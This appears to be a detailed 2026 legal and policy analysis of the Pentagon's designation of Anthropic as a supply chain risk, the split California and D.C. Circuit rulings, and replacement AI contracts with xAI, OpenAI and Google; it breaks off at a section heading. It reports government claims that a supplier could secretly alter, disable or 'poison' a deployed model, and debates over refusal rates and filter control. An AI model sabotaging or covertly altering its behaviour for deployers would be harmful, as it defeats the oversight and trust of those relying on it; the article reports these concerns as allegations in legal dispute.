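Michael set out the justification in a four-page memorandum on March 2, three days after Hegseth's post announcing the decision, and Hegseth signed the determination the next day. Michael argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. He said this risk rose when Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law, and again when it asked for an "approval role". He also cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" and its questions about the operation. His complaint about the press became important in court because the government may not generally punish a company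 for criticising it.

Michael was still negotiating on the morning of March 4, when he emailed Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Anthropic received the letter designating it a supply chain risk at 8:48 that evening. According to Axios' *How Anthropic's Pentagon deal could get revived* (2026), many people at Anthropic or advising Amodei also believed they had been very close to a deal. If so, the remaining disagreement was probably about a few sentences on surveillance and weapons. It is hard to believe Michael would have settled for a few sentences of contract language from a company he expected to sabotage its own software.

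The military meanwhile went on using Claude in the war with Iran, to help identify potential targets, as Fortune (2026) reported on March 7.

### What civilian agencies did

Civilian agencies had no part in the quarrel and nothing in the Section 3252 determination applied to them, but they moved faster than the Pentagon. On the evening of Trump's post and over the following days:

- GSA suspended Claude on its USAi site and announced that it "stands with the President";
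- the Office of Personnel Management blocked access;
- State Department staff received instructions to cancel everything with Anthropic and remove it as a subcontractor, "[p]er POTUS";
- the Nuclear Regulatory Commission rejected a request to authorise a Claude model, on a Saturday;
- the Treasury and the Federal Housing Finance Agency announced on X that they were ending all use;
- the National Nuclear Security Administration issued stop-work orders;
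- Veterans Affairs suspended access, and Homeland Security told its staff to set up firewall blocks.

The departments of Commerce and Health and Human Services, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and NASA also removed or restricted Claude. These agencies were mostly acting on a social media post, and in their messages they cited the president's wishes more than any assessment of the product. The $1 offers had also made Claude easy to drop, because agencies had committed so little money to it.

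The effects spread to companies that sell to the government. One of Anthropic's partners switched from Claude to a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration. More than 100 corporate customers contacted Anthropic because they were worried about being associated with it. The District Court suspended the orders on March 26.

### The case against a supplier's veto

The Pentagon's best argument is that publicly accountable officials should decide how the military uses AI. Law, military policy and safety testing already restrict what soldiers may do, and the people who set those restrictions answer to voters or to officials whom voters can replace. A company's usage policy adds limits that no elected official has approved. The company also interprets its own policy, so an officer who thinks an operation is legal may still have to wonder whether the company's lawyers would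 object.

Michael adds that nobody can write down every exception in advance for a department of three million people. As an official told Albergotti, "You can't lead tactical ops by exception." Even if the company never objects to anything, commanders who fear losing a tool mid-campaign will avoid building plans around it or pay for a second one.

Michael also applies the argument to the model itself. He said on the All In podcast, as Semafor reported, that Boeing could use Claude to build commercial jets but not fighters, because he did not trust the output of a model with its maker's "policy bias". In court, according to Lawfare, the government said it feared undisclosed guardrails that put the company's private morality into its products and could endanger troops and civilians. Anthropic does train Claude on principles it has chosen, and a subtle effect on a weapons design would be hard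 to spot. But other companies' models could have the same problem, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The government's remaining reason for singling out Anthropic was that it did not trust the company.

Michael also accuses AI companies of hypocrisy for buying databases and scraping the internet while telling the Pentagon not to analyse commercial data. This argument is less persuasive, because the government can put someone on a watch list and a company that trains a chatbot on that person's posts cannot.

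### The case for the two restrictions

Anthropic's two restrictions rest on different arguments. The argument for the weapons restriction is mainly technical. In his *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei accepts partly autonomous weapons, like those in Ukraine, and says that fully autonomous ones "may prove critical" for national defence. He objects that today's models are too unreliable to choose and attack targets alone. A language model can confidently make things up, and can answer the same prompt differently on two occasions, which could be fatal in a weapon.

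This argument will not hold indefinitely, because models improve. Testing could also have narrowed the disagreement, since Anthropic knows how its models fail and the Pentagon knows the conditions in which it would use them. Amodei says he offered to work with the Pentagon on reliability research and that it did not accept. The Pentagon could answer that the restriction is unnecessary because it tests weapons itself and would not field one that failed. How reassuring that is depends on how much one trusts the Pentagon's testing, which it had recently cut back.

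Amodei concedes that much of the surveillance he wants to prevent may be legal, but he argues that the law has not caught up with AI. In his account, Congress and the courts allowed the government to buy scattered records when nobody could assemble them into a picture of each person's life, and AI can now do so automatically for the whole population. In his emails, he also raised a technical concern that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended.

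The Pentagon's objection has more force here, because deciding that a law is out of date is normally legislators' job. Albergotti quotes a Lawfare argument that Congress should set these rules, rather than leave them to bargaining between a defence secretary and a chief executive. But Congress had not acted, and a supplier can decline a sale without justifying it on democratic grounds. Nor did Anthropic claim a right to the Pentagon's business. Amodei repeatedly offered to help move the military to another supplier, and said Claude would remain available for as long as the transition required.

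The argument against a veto therefore justifies ending the contract much better than it justifies what followed. Anthropic sued on March 9, and the Justice Department told the court that month that the company's terms of service had become "unacceptable to the Executive Branch" for national security reasons, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Officials Fire Back at Anthropic Over AI Tool Ban* (2026). But a ban on autonomous weapons posed no clear danger to the SEC, and a contractor's unrelated use of Claude would not obviously give Anthropic any say over a military operation.

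## Two courts on the exclusion of Anthropic

Two federal courts reached opposite results on Anthropic's exclusion. On August 27, 2026, Judge Lin in California found that the government had illegally punished the company for its public statements. On September 25, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the Pentagon's decision to keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' military work. Both rulings can stand because the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes, and each court reviewed only one of the designations.

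### Two statutes and two routes to court

Hegseth signed two designation letters on the same day in March, according to Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures*. One relied on Section 3252, which Congress passed after worrying in 2010 that a global technology industry had left military networks open to attack. The other relied on Section 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The two sections define supply chain risk in similar terms, but small differences in wording led the courts to read the definitions very differently.

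| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do to the product | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" it | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" it |
| Possible effects on its use | "deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" | "deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" |
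| Purchases covered | Pentagon national security systems | Information technology across the government |
| Where a supplier can sue | A federal district court | The D.C. Circuit, within 60 days of notice |

Lin based her reading of Section 3252 on the word "adversary" and the hostile verbs that follow it, and she also based her ruling on two constitutional violations. The D.C. Circuit's reading of Section 4713 depended on the word "manipulate".

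Hickey (2026) explains in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* that, under the 2018 Act, an excluded supplier takes its challenge straight to the D.C. Circuit. Congress created no such route for Section 3252. Anthropic therefore filed two cases on March 9 and included its challenges to Trump's order and Hegseth's post on X in the California case. It had by then received the Pentagon's notice under Section 4713 but not the determination behind it, which it received on March 19, according to its appeal brief (Anthropic, 2026).

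### The first orders

Anthropic asked both courts for temporary relief, and one granted it. On March 26, Lin issued a preliminary injunction, an order that holds until the court decides the case. She called the government's theory "Orwellian" and restored the situation as it stood on February 27, before Trump's post. Her order did not require the Pentagon to use Claude, and the Pentagon could still lawfully change suppliers. The government appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, but never asked for an emergency suspension of the injunction. Both sides later agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit had ruled.

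On April 8, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the Section 4713 exclusion. The three judges accepted that Anthropic would suffer "some degree of irreparable harm". But they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing the military's AI supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. They left the legal questions for later and scheduled an early hearing.

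### Judge Lin's ruling

Lin's broadest finding was that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. Under the First Amendment, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary speaker, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government could still win by proving that it would have done the same thing without the speech.

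The government argued that a disagreement over contract terms is not speech, and that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused without going public. Lin rejected both points. Amodei had been arguing about how governments should use AI, a public question much larger than one contract. She relied on the language and timing of the orders to assess motive. The two restrictions had been in place for two years, yet the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no mention of a supply chain risk in the record from before the dispute reached the press. Trump and Hegseth announced the punishment the day after Amodei's public refusal.

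The government also hurt its own case by stating in a filing that the Pentagon feared Anthropic might secretly alter a future model regardless of what the contract allowed. Lin took this as a concession that Anthropic could not have avoided the orders by accepting the Pentagon's terms on February 27. That is doubtful, because three days earlier Hegseth had offered to let the company avoid them by doing so. But Lin's reading does expose a problem with the government's explanation, since accepting the terms would not have stopped Anthropic from sabotaging a model.

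The government asked for the more lenient test that courts use when an agency acts as an employer or a customer. Lin thought that test might suit a cancelled contract, but not an order telling every agency and every military contractor to stop doing business with a company. She said Anthropic would have won under either test. At the hearing, she asked the government's lawyer whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment. The lawyer would not answer yes or no.

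Lin's second finding concerned fair procedure. Under the Fifth Amendment, the government must normally give a company notice and a chance to reply before labeling it a danger and barring it from contracts. Lin relied heavily on a decision the D.C. Circuit had issued nine days earlier about Hesai, a company the Pentagon had listed as a "Chinese military company".

A chance to reply could have made a difference. Michael's memorandum warned mainly of interference in the middle of an operation, and Anthropic could have explained that this was technically impossible. Michael repeated the warning in a sworn statement on March 17 but left it out of his next one, a week later. By summer the government's lawyers were arguing instead that Anthropic might "poison" a future version. Lin replied that the Pentagon tests each new model and decides when to install it, so there was time to hear from the company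 first.

Lin held that Section 3252 is aimed at covert acts and hacking. Anthropic had stated its terms openly. In her view, a supplier does not become a potential adversary by asking awkward questions or being stubborn about a contract, even if officials stop trusting it as a result.

Hegseth had also skipped required steps. Congress requires the secretary to consider less intrusive measures and to explain to its committees why they would not work. Hegseth sent the committees six identical letters with no such explanation. Pentagon rules call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it instead, while still negotiating with Anthropic.

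The record behind the decision was thin, and nearly all of it came after Hegseth's announcement. The exception was a vendor's background report on Anthropic, dated two days after Hegseth threatened the designation. The District Court found no evidence in the report of the risks he later claimed. Officials may have had worries they never wrote down, but a court reviewing an agency's decision looks in the record for the reasons the agency had at the time.

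The government conceded that Hegseth had no power to order military contractors to stop all business with Anthropic, and argued that his post giving that order therefore had no legal effect. Lin was not satisfied, because Hegseth had never withdrawn the post and the government's lawyer had refused in March to accept an injunction against it. She noted that the Pentagon could enforce the order quietly by declining to renew contracts with companies that ignored it.

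Anthropic lost some claims. Lin rejected its argument that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, which Anthropic had supported only with passing references to other laws. Five defendants (Health and Human Services, Commerce, Veterans Affairs, the SEC and NASA) won on the claim that agencies had issued unauthorised orders, because the record did not show that these five had made final decisions, but they lost on the speech and fair procedure claims. Defendants that had taken no part in the exclusion, such as the Social Security Administration and the Federal Reserve Board, won on every claim.

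### The D.C. Circuit's majority

At the D.C. Circuit's hearing on May 19, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, both Trump appointees, seemed inclined to side with the Pentagon. Katsas worried that Claude was unpredictable and Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. This is a weak reason to exclude only Anthropic, since the government had conceded in California that Claude was no riskier in this respect than its rivals.

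Katsas's written opinion, which Rao joined, is more firmly based on the words of Section 4713. He used the ordinary dictionary meanings of "manipulate", "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control", and "deny", "to decline to grant or allow". By these definitions, Anthropic arranges how Claude works by training it to refuse certain tasks, and so denies the customer some uses. Katsas called this a "certainty" rather than a mere risk, according to the conservative site RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). He did not doubt that Anthropic acted with "noble intentions", but thought motive was irrelevant under this statute.

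Anthropic had argued that words such as "sabotage" and "maliciously" showed what kind of conduct Congress had in mind. Katsas replied that not all the verbs implied bad intent, and someone can indeed "extract data" innocently. He also used the contrast with Section 3252 to explain Lin's result. In his view, she could reasonably find that Anthropic was not an adversary under that section, while the Pentagon could still exclude it under a law that covers "any person".

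Lin also focused on the usage policy, which is a purely contractual limit, while Katsas focused on training, which shapes what a model will do wherever it runs. But every frontier AI company trains its models to refuse some requests. On Katsas's reading, OpenAI, Google and xAI also manipulate their products, and the Pentagon would only need to object to the result to exclude them too.

The majority then accepted Hegseth's finding that less intrusive measures were not reasonably available. Anthropic's main alternative was an ordinary cancellation, which would have avoided the label. Katsas thought that cancelling for the same stated security reasons would have been just as damaging, and he doubted the claimed harm because the company's value had risen so much. He also allowed Hegseth to prefer a "clean break" to a slow, expensive review of each system that used Claude, according to the National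 Law Review.

In California, the government made a better argument for going beyond cancellation. Much of the military's use of Claude came through other suppliers, so ending Anthropic's own agreement would not have ended that use. Lin gave this argument little weight because Michael never mentioned it in his memorandum and ordinary procurement rules already provide ways to deal with subcontractors.

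Katsas held that a chance to object afterwards was fair procedure because the Pentagon had a legitimate need to act quickly. Hegseth had formally found an "urgent national security interest". That urgency is hard to reconcile with his plan to keep using Claude for up to six months, although the Pentagon could reasonably say that a long withdrawal has to start immediately.

The courts disagree most sharply over retaliation. Katsas found no causal link between Anthropic's advocacy and its exclusion. He reasoned that the Pentagon had worked with the company for years while it campaigned publicly for AI safety, and had kept negotiating after the company published articles calling for limits. The new element was the company's refusal to accept "all lawful uses". All three judges had hinted at this view in an April order that traced the determination to a refusal by Anthropic. The Volokh Conspiracy's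 *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduces the order.

The courts disagreed partly because they were reviewing different actions. A contract dispute can explain why the Pentagon stopped using Claude, but not why the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had to, and only Lin was reviewing the orders that covered agencies outside the Pentagon. But she also found the Section 3252 designation itself retaliatory, and Hegseth made both designations on the same day after the same dispute.

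The history Katsas recounts is good evidence that advocacy alone did not provoke the Pentagon. But Michael wrote that Anthropic's hostility "through the press" had raised the risk, so officials were probably reacting to both the contract dispute and Anthropic's speech. If so, the legal question is whether they would have gone as far over the contract alone, and Lin at least made the government try to prove that they would have.

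### Judge Henderson's dissent

Karen LeCraft Henderson, a George H. W. Bush appointee, had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing, according to Law&Crime's *Judge surprisingly unloads on Hegseth's 'spectacular overreach'*. Her dissent is narrower and deals only with the meaning of "supply chain risk" in Section 4713, an issue that would have been enough to decide the case for Anthropic.

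Henderson applied a common rule that a general phrase at the end of a statutory list takes its meaning from the specific items before it. Because "otherwise manipulate" follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", she read it as covering "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". She thought the Act's history supported this reading, because Congress was worried about "nefarious actors". She warned that under the majority's "sterilized definition" a contractor becomes a certain risk merely by being "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions" that the Pentagon considers unreasonable.

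Under her reading, the hostile words add meaning to the statute. If "manipulate" means any skilful arrangement, every act of sabotage is already a manipulation, and Congress did not need to mention sabotage. The phrase "any person" helps the majority less than it appears to, because it establishes who can pose a risk but not what they must do. Congress may have wanted to cover a dishonest employee or a domestic criminal as well as a foreign government. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also faults the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own statements describe a different kind of threat.

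### A supplier that is not getting paid

The National Law Review tests the majority's reading on a company that provides software over the internet and can cut off customers who don't pay. Suppose such a company runs the maintenance schedule at an air base and locks any account that is 90 days overdue. By designing the product this way, the company has skilfully arranged how it operates, in Katsas's sense. When the lock comes on, the company "denies" use of the software because it declines to allow the customer to use it. It does not matter that the company only wants to be paid. The company meets the definition on the day it installs the software, even if the Pentagon never misses a payment.

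Under Henderson's reading, the company would be safe from exclusion as long as the contract disclosed the lock, but it could be excluded for hiding a switch that let it ground aircraft during a pay dispute. Lin read Section 3252 to also require the Pentagon to show that it had reason to fear an adversary.

The Pentagon could not exclude the company on the definition alone. The secretary must also find that exclusion is necessary for national security and that no milder measure would be enough, and in this case paying the bill would seem to be enough. The Pentagon could also insist on a contract that requires the supplier to keep working during a dispute, as its standard contracts do. The example therefore shows that the definition no longer filters out much, though it does not prove that officials will start excluding ordinary software companies. Such cases now have to be filtered out by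 the other findings, which the majority reviewed with considerable deference.

### The arguments of outside groups

Anthropic had unusually broad support at the D.C. Circuit. In March alone, a dozen outside groups filed or offered friend-of-the-court briefs on its side, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse docket. They included retired military leaders, the American Civil Liberties Union, Catholic theologians, and employees of OpenAI and Google writing in a personal capacity. In another brief, 149 former judges argued that courts should defer to the government's judgment about security facts but not about what a law means, according to MLex's *Former US judges say designation of Anthropic as risk goes against law* (2026). The majority mostly deferred on the facts and reached its reading of "manipulate" by interpreting the statute, so the former judges' argument does not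 fully rebut that reading.

The Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy think tank, filed a more practical brief. It asked the court to take seriously the requirement to consider less intrusive measures, which it saw as Congress's way of preventing "exclusion by implication or inertia". This brief was perhaps the most useful to other suppliers, because it offered a limit that does not depend on anyone's motives. The "clean break" reasoning leaves that limit fairly weak, since an agency can nearly always say that a complete ban is simpler than a partial one.

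The America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by veterans of Trump's first administration, disagreed with Lin the day after her ruling. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepted that national security "cannot become a phrase that ends judicial review", and that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objected that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty commanders face when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. This is the most reasonable form of the government's case, but it is an argument for finding another supplier, which Lin had expressly left the Pentagon free to do. It gives little support to Trump's order to civilian agencies or to Hegseth's ban on unrelated business.

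Trade associations were more worried about their own members. In a brief that Lin quoted, several described "contracts terminated, partnerships frozen, workflows thrown into disarray" in the weeks before her injunction. Some members had built Claude into products they sold to the government and did not know what they had to remove. ACT, which represents app developers, warned that small firms would avoid new tools if a leading one could "become illegal to use tomorrow".

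After the D.C. Circuit ruled, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) argued that the majority had turned a protection against foreign spying into a way to pressure suppliers. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) objects mainly that the decision treats an open licence term like a hostile act. The association had already backed Anthropic in court, and its members have an obvious interest in keeping control of their products. Its concern is still fair, because a supplier asked to drop a term in the next contract negotiation would think of Section 4713 even if the official didn't mention it.

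### What remains in force

Lin's ruling removes the Section 3252 designation and Hegseth's ban on unrelated business. It also stops the agencies she ruled against from carrying out Trump's order. Agencies do not have to buy Claude and can drop it for ordinary reasons such as price or quality. Lin refused the government's request to delay the injunction by seven days, noting that the government had been under the earlier injunction for five months without identifying any harm.

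The D.C. Circuit's ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and barring its use in Pentagon work, as the Associated Press's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) reports. Since Section 4713 applies across federal procurement, a civilian agency could in principle make its own finding against Anthropic or another supplier. If it did so merely to carry out Trump's order, the finding would probably conflict with Lin's injunction.

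A firm that sells boots to the Army can therefore use Claude to design a civilian shoe, but probably not to write its progress reports to the Army. The standard contract clause forbids using an excluded product "as part of the performance of the contract". According to the National Law Review, it is unclear whether this covers a payroll or accounting tool that runs on Claude and serves the whole firm. Contractors have also been getting varying requests to certify that they do not use Anthropic's products, and some may find it easiest to drop Claude altogether. Hegseth's ban on unrelated business would then still have some effect because companies' lawyers are cautious, even though a court struck it down and the government stopped defending it.

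The California judgment was still in effect when the D.C. Circuit ruled. It is unclear whether the government has since appealed that judgment. The paused Ninth Circuit appeal concerns only the March injunction, which the August ruling has largely superseded.

On October 13, Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (a rehearing en banc). The government opposed the request on November 18. Courts rarely grant such requests, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks this one will probably succeed. He cites three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Three cases are a small sample, but the split over "manipulate" gives the full court a clear question to answer. The request was still pending when Morse wrote on November 20. If the judges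 refuse it, Anthropic can turn to the Supreme Court, and the Pentagon can keep excluding Claude in the meantime.

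## The agreements that replaced Claude on classified networks

The Pentagon began arranging replacements for Claude while it was still negotiating with Anthropic. It reached an agreement with xAI in the week of Hegseth's ultimatum, one with OpenAI on the day the ultimatum expired, and one with Google two months later. On May 1, 2026, it announced eight suppliers for its networks classified secret and above. xAI, OpenAI and Google all accepted the "any lawful use" term that Anthropic had refused, but their agreements differ in their written limits and in who controls a model's filters.

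### xAI

A defence official confirmed xAI's agreement the day before Hegseth met Amodei, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026). Until then, Claude had been the only model on the systems the military uses for its most sensitive intelligence work, weapons development and operations. A second supplier made Hegseth's threat to remove Claude more credible, although the military turned out to need Claude for months more.

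xAI accepted the Pentagon's terms without reservation, according to Abdullahi's *Elon Musk’s xAI Signs Deal to Bring Grok Into Classified Military Systems* (2026). That was probably much of xAI's appeal. Michael said on a podcast that he wanted a partner for work on autonomous weapons "who's not going to wig out in the middle" (quoted in WTOP News, *Pentagon’s chief tech officer says he clashed with AI company Anthropic*, 2026).

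### OpenAI's three limits

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced the company's agreement late on February 27, hours after Trump told agencies to stop using Claude, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026). He has since described the deal as "definitely rushed". The next day the company published three "red lines" and part of the contract in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). It said the military would not use its technology for:

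- mass domestic surveillance;
- directing autonomous weapons;
- high-stakes automated decisions, such as a "social credit" system.

The limits in the contract are narrower than this list. The contract first allows the Pentagon to use the system "for all lawful purposes", and most of the limits that follow depend on existing law or policy.

Under the weapons clause, the system will not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. No law bans such weapons in war, so the clause depends mainly on the Pentagon's own Directive 3000.09, which sets a flexible standard of human judgment. If the directive does not require human control of a particular weapon, the clause does not stop OpenAI's model from directing it. The third limit likewise covers only decisions that already require human approval.

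OpenAI argues that the Pentagon cannot weaken these limits by rewriting its policies, because the contract refers to the rules "as they exist today". The published excerpt only partly supports this. A sentence about testing gives the directive's date, January 25, 2023, but the clause on human control mentions "Department policy" without a date. Another part of the contract may settle the question, which matters because Trump ordered an update to the directive in June.

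The surveillance clause changed most. The first version barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, which left room for an office to analyse lawfully bought phone location records. On March 2, OpenAI and the Pentagon added that the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance", and that this covers deliberate tracking with commercially acquired personal data. An analyst could no longer ask the model to identify Americans at a protest from purchased records. The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" still leave a gap. If the analyst were tracing a foreign agent through the same records, the model might also describe the movements of hundreds of nearby Americans, and the Pentagon could call that incidental.

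OpenAI added that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would need a separate agreement to use its services. This may be the most useful protection, since those agencies do much of the government's surveillance. But the published contract language does not include it, and OpenAI reports that the Pentagon "affirmed" it.

### How limits fit beside "any lawful use"

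A limit that repeats current law adds no restriction on the Pentagon today, and protects OpenAI only if the law changes and the contract does not. The March 2 language goes further because it covers buying and analysing commercial data, which can be legal. It works as an exception to the general permission, and courts usually let a specific clause prevail over a general one.

OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack, including its filters. One way to reconcile this with the general permission is to separate what the Pentagon may ask for from what OpenAI must deliver. If an officer asks the model to rank targets for a lawful strike and a filter blocks the request, then on this reading neither the request nor OpenAI's failure to answer it breaks the contract.

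This arrangement gives OpenAI more technical control than Anthropic had. OpenAI runs its own filters and can update them while the military is using the model, whereas Anthropic could not change a deployed Claude model. Michael nevertheless justified Anthropic's exclusion partly by warning that it might alter Claude's behaviour during a war. The Pentagon evidently trusted OpenAI to use its control acceptably. Trump's June memorandum, NSPM-11, then told agencies to ensure that no supplier could block or degrade an AI system the military depends on. OpenAI has not explained publicly how its control over the filters fits with that order.

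OpenAI also argues that its models cannot power fully autonomous weapons because they run only in the cloud, and such weapons need a model on board. This argument works well for a drone that has to keep flying when an enemy jams its radio, but it is weaker for a drone with a working data link, which could take instructions from a model in a data centre.

OpenAI's other safeguard is its cleared staff, whom it promises to keep "in the loop". Under the amended contract of February 27, the engineers have the more practical job of helping government employees install and use the system. The Intercept found that OpenAI can send them to "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands. An engineer in a command centre may well notice a forbidden use that nobody at headquarters would see. But it would be awkward for engineers to report a commander they are there to help.

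The same amendment has a section called "System Oversight", which the government blacked out completely. The papers released on xAI and Google contain no such section, but they don't include those companies' agreements for classified networks, which may have one. OpenAI says it could end the contract if the Pentagon breaks the terms.

### "Minimal refusal rates"

An earlier version of OpenAI's contract, numbered P00003, suggests that the Pentagon wanted a much more compliant model. It lists testing and refining "OpenAI Mission Models" among the company's tasks, and defines these as models designed for national security that "have minimal refusal rates". The Intercept also obtained a separate document, signed by both sides on February 6, which indicates that OpenAI agreed to a version of P00003 that day.

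OpenAI says the Pentagon proposed the phrase, OpenAI rejected it, and the Pentagon removed it before anyone signed. The government's lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI. Trevor Tiedeman, an aide to Michael, suggested there might be "wires crossing" and promised a full explanation, but stopped replying. Days later the lawyer wrote that the document was not the final version and that the correct one would follow, without giving a date.

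OpenAI's account is plausible, because two versions of an amendment can carry the same number and an official could easily release the wrong one. But the February 6 signature and the lawyer's first answer are evidence against it, and only the final text would settle the matter. OpenAI's denial is also broader than the Pentagon's. OpenAI says it "has never agreed" to such language, while the Pentagon says the phrase is not in any "active" contract, which would be true even if OpenAI had signed the clause on February 6 and the two sides had replaced it three weeks later. The February 27 amendment keeps the heading about mission models, but the government redacted everything under it.

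Both sides accept that the Pentagon asked for fewer refusals. That is not sinister in itself, since the consumer version of ChatGPT declines to help prioritise drone strikes, and Anthropic had trained Claude Gov to refuse less than its ordinary models. Khlaaf, of the AI Now Institute, thinks the phrase probably meant "little or no safeguards". The definition partly supports her reading, because it makes no exception for unlawful requests. It would also have been hard to reconcile with OpenAI's public statement that it was unwilling to remove key technical safeguards for national security work.

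### Google

In late April, Google amended its Pentagon contract to put Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose", according to Tom's Hardware. eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* reports that the amendment includes language against domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons but gives Google no right to "control or veto" lawful operational decisions. Google must also help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) describes the deal as more permissive than OpenAI's.

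If a Gemini filter blocked the officer's lawful request in the earlier example, the Pentagon could ask Google to change the filter, and Google has agreed to help. Google's written limits therefore look more like a statement of shared expectations than a restriction it can enforce. Google said in a statement quoted by 9to5Google that it opposes using AI for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight". The literal wording could permit mass surveillance if a person oversees it, though Google may have meant the qualification to apply only to weapons.

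More than 600 employees, many of them at Google DeepMind, signed a protest letter to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive. Alex Turner, a DeepMind research scientist, criticised the lack of a veto and the promise to modify filters, and wrote that he had "spent the last 2 months trying to prevent this", according to Fortune (2026). The protest was much smaller than the one over Project Maven in 2018, and this time the company defended the agreement.

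Internal objections may still have affected other projects. In February, after an internal ethics review, Google had withdrawn from a $100 million Pentagon competition to build voice-controlled drone swarms. Withdrawing from a competition to build one kind of weapon is easier than controlling what customers do with a general-purpose model.

### The eight agreements of May 1

The Pentagon's announcement on the morning of May 1 named SpaceX (which now owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. The Pentagon added Oracle a few hours later. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) notes that the Pentagon did not give a date for putting the models on classified networks or say how much it would pay, if anything.

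Among the suppliers, SpaceX, OpenAI and Google train leading models, while Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle mainly provide secure computing. Nvidia and Reflection were part of what Michael called a new effort on "open source" models. A supplier that provides an open model gives up most control over how the customer uses it.

| Supplier | Permitted use | Known limits | Control of filters |
|---|---|---|---|
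| xAI | All lawful use | None published | Not public |
| OpenAI | All lawful purposes | Clauses on surveillance, autonomous weapons and high-stakes decisions | OpenAI |
| Google | Any lawful government purpose | Language on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, with no veto | Google, which must help adjust them on request |
| Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle | Lawful operational use | None published | Not public |

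Michael defended the agreements by saying it was "irresponsible" to depend on one supplier. In September he made the case again without relying on the quarrel with Anthropic, arguing that the military would have been stuck if its only model had fallen behind the competition. That is a strong argument for having several suppliers, but it does not explain why all of them had to accept the same permission. According to one report, officials also hoped the new deals would push Anthropic to give way. In July, Warren cited that report as a sign that the Pentagon was using its negotiations with other companies to pressure Anthropic.

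### Reflection and Warren's questions

Reflection, a start-up backed by Nvidia, was the oddest choice because it had not publicly released any model when the Pentagon approved it for classified networks. The Pentagon may have wanted an early relationship with an American developer of open models, and an agreement without a published price might commit the Pentagon to very little. But outsiders could not compare Reflection's technology with its competitors', and the Pentagon did not publish its selection criteria.

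In her letter of July 6, Warren asked what those criteria were, and whether anyone representing Donald Trump Jr. had discussed the award with officials. She also asked whether other companies had failed to reach an agreement. She wanted the full text of all eight contracts, with answers by July 20 and in unclassified form where possible. Her most important questions were about differences between the contracts:

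- whether all eight companies had the same terms;
- whether the Pentagon had offered any of them narrower language than it offered Anthropic in February;
- whether OpenAI's terms had changed between February 28 and May 1;
- how xAI's February agreement differed from those announced in May;
- whether the contracts allowed "incidental, non-targeted surveillance".

The Pentagon apparently asked Anthropic to delete a clause on bulk data near the end of their talks, then within days accepted a limit on commercially acquired data in its agreement with OpenAI. If the two clauses were similar, the dispute with Anthropic was less about surveillance than either side claimed. The contracts would show whether the clauses were similar.

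Public statements since then have addressed a few of Warren's points indirectly, but have not provided the contract language she asked for. Two days after the letter, OpenAI said its three restrictions still applied. In early November, Michael told a Wall Street Journal conference that developing targets relied less on AI than on intelligence reports, satellite imagery and other human-led work, as Hindustan Times' *U.S. Was Unprepared for Drone Warfare, Pentagon’s Emil Michael Says* reports. He insisted on "appropriate human judgment at every level", but would not discuss the strike on an Iranian girls' school. An AI targeting system had been used in planning that strike.

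### OpenAI's July principles

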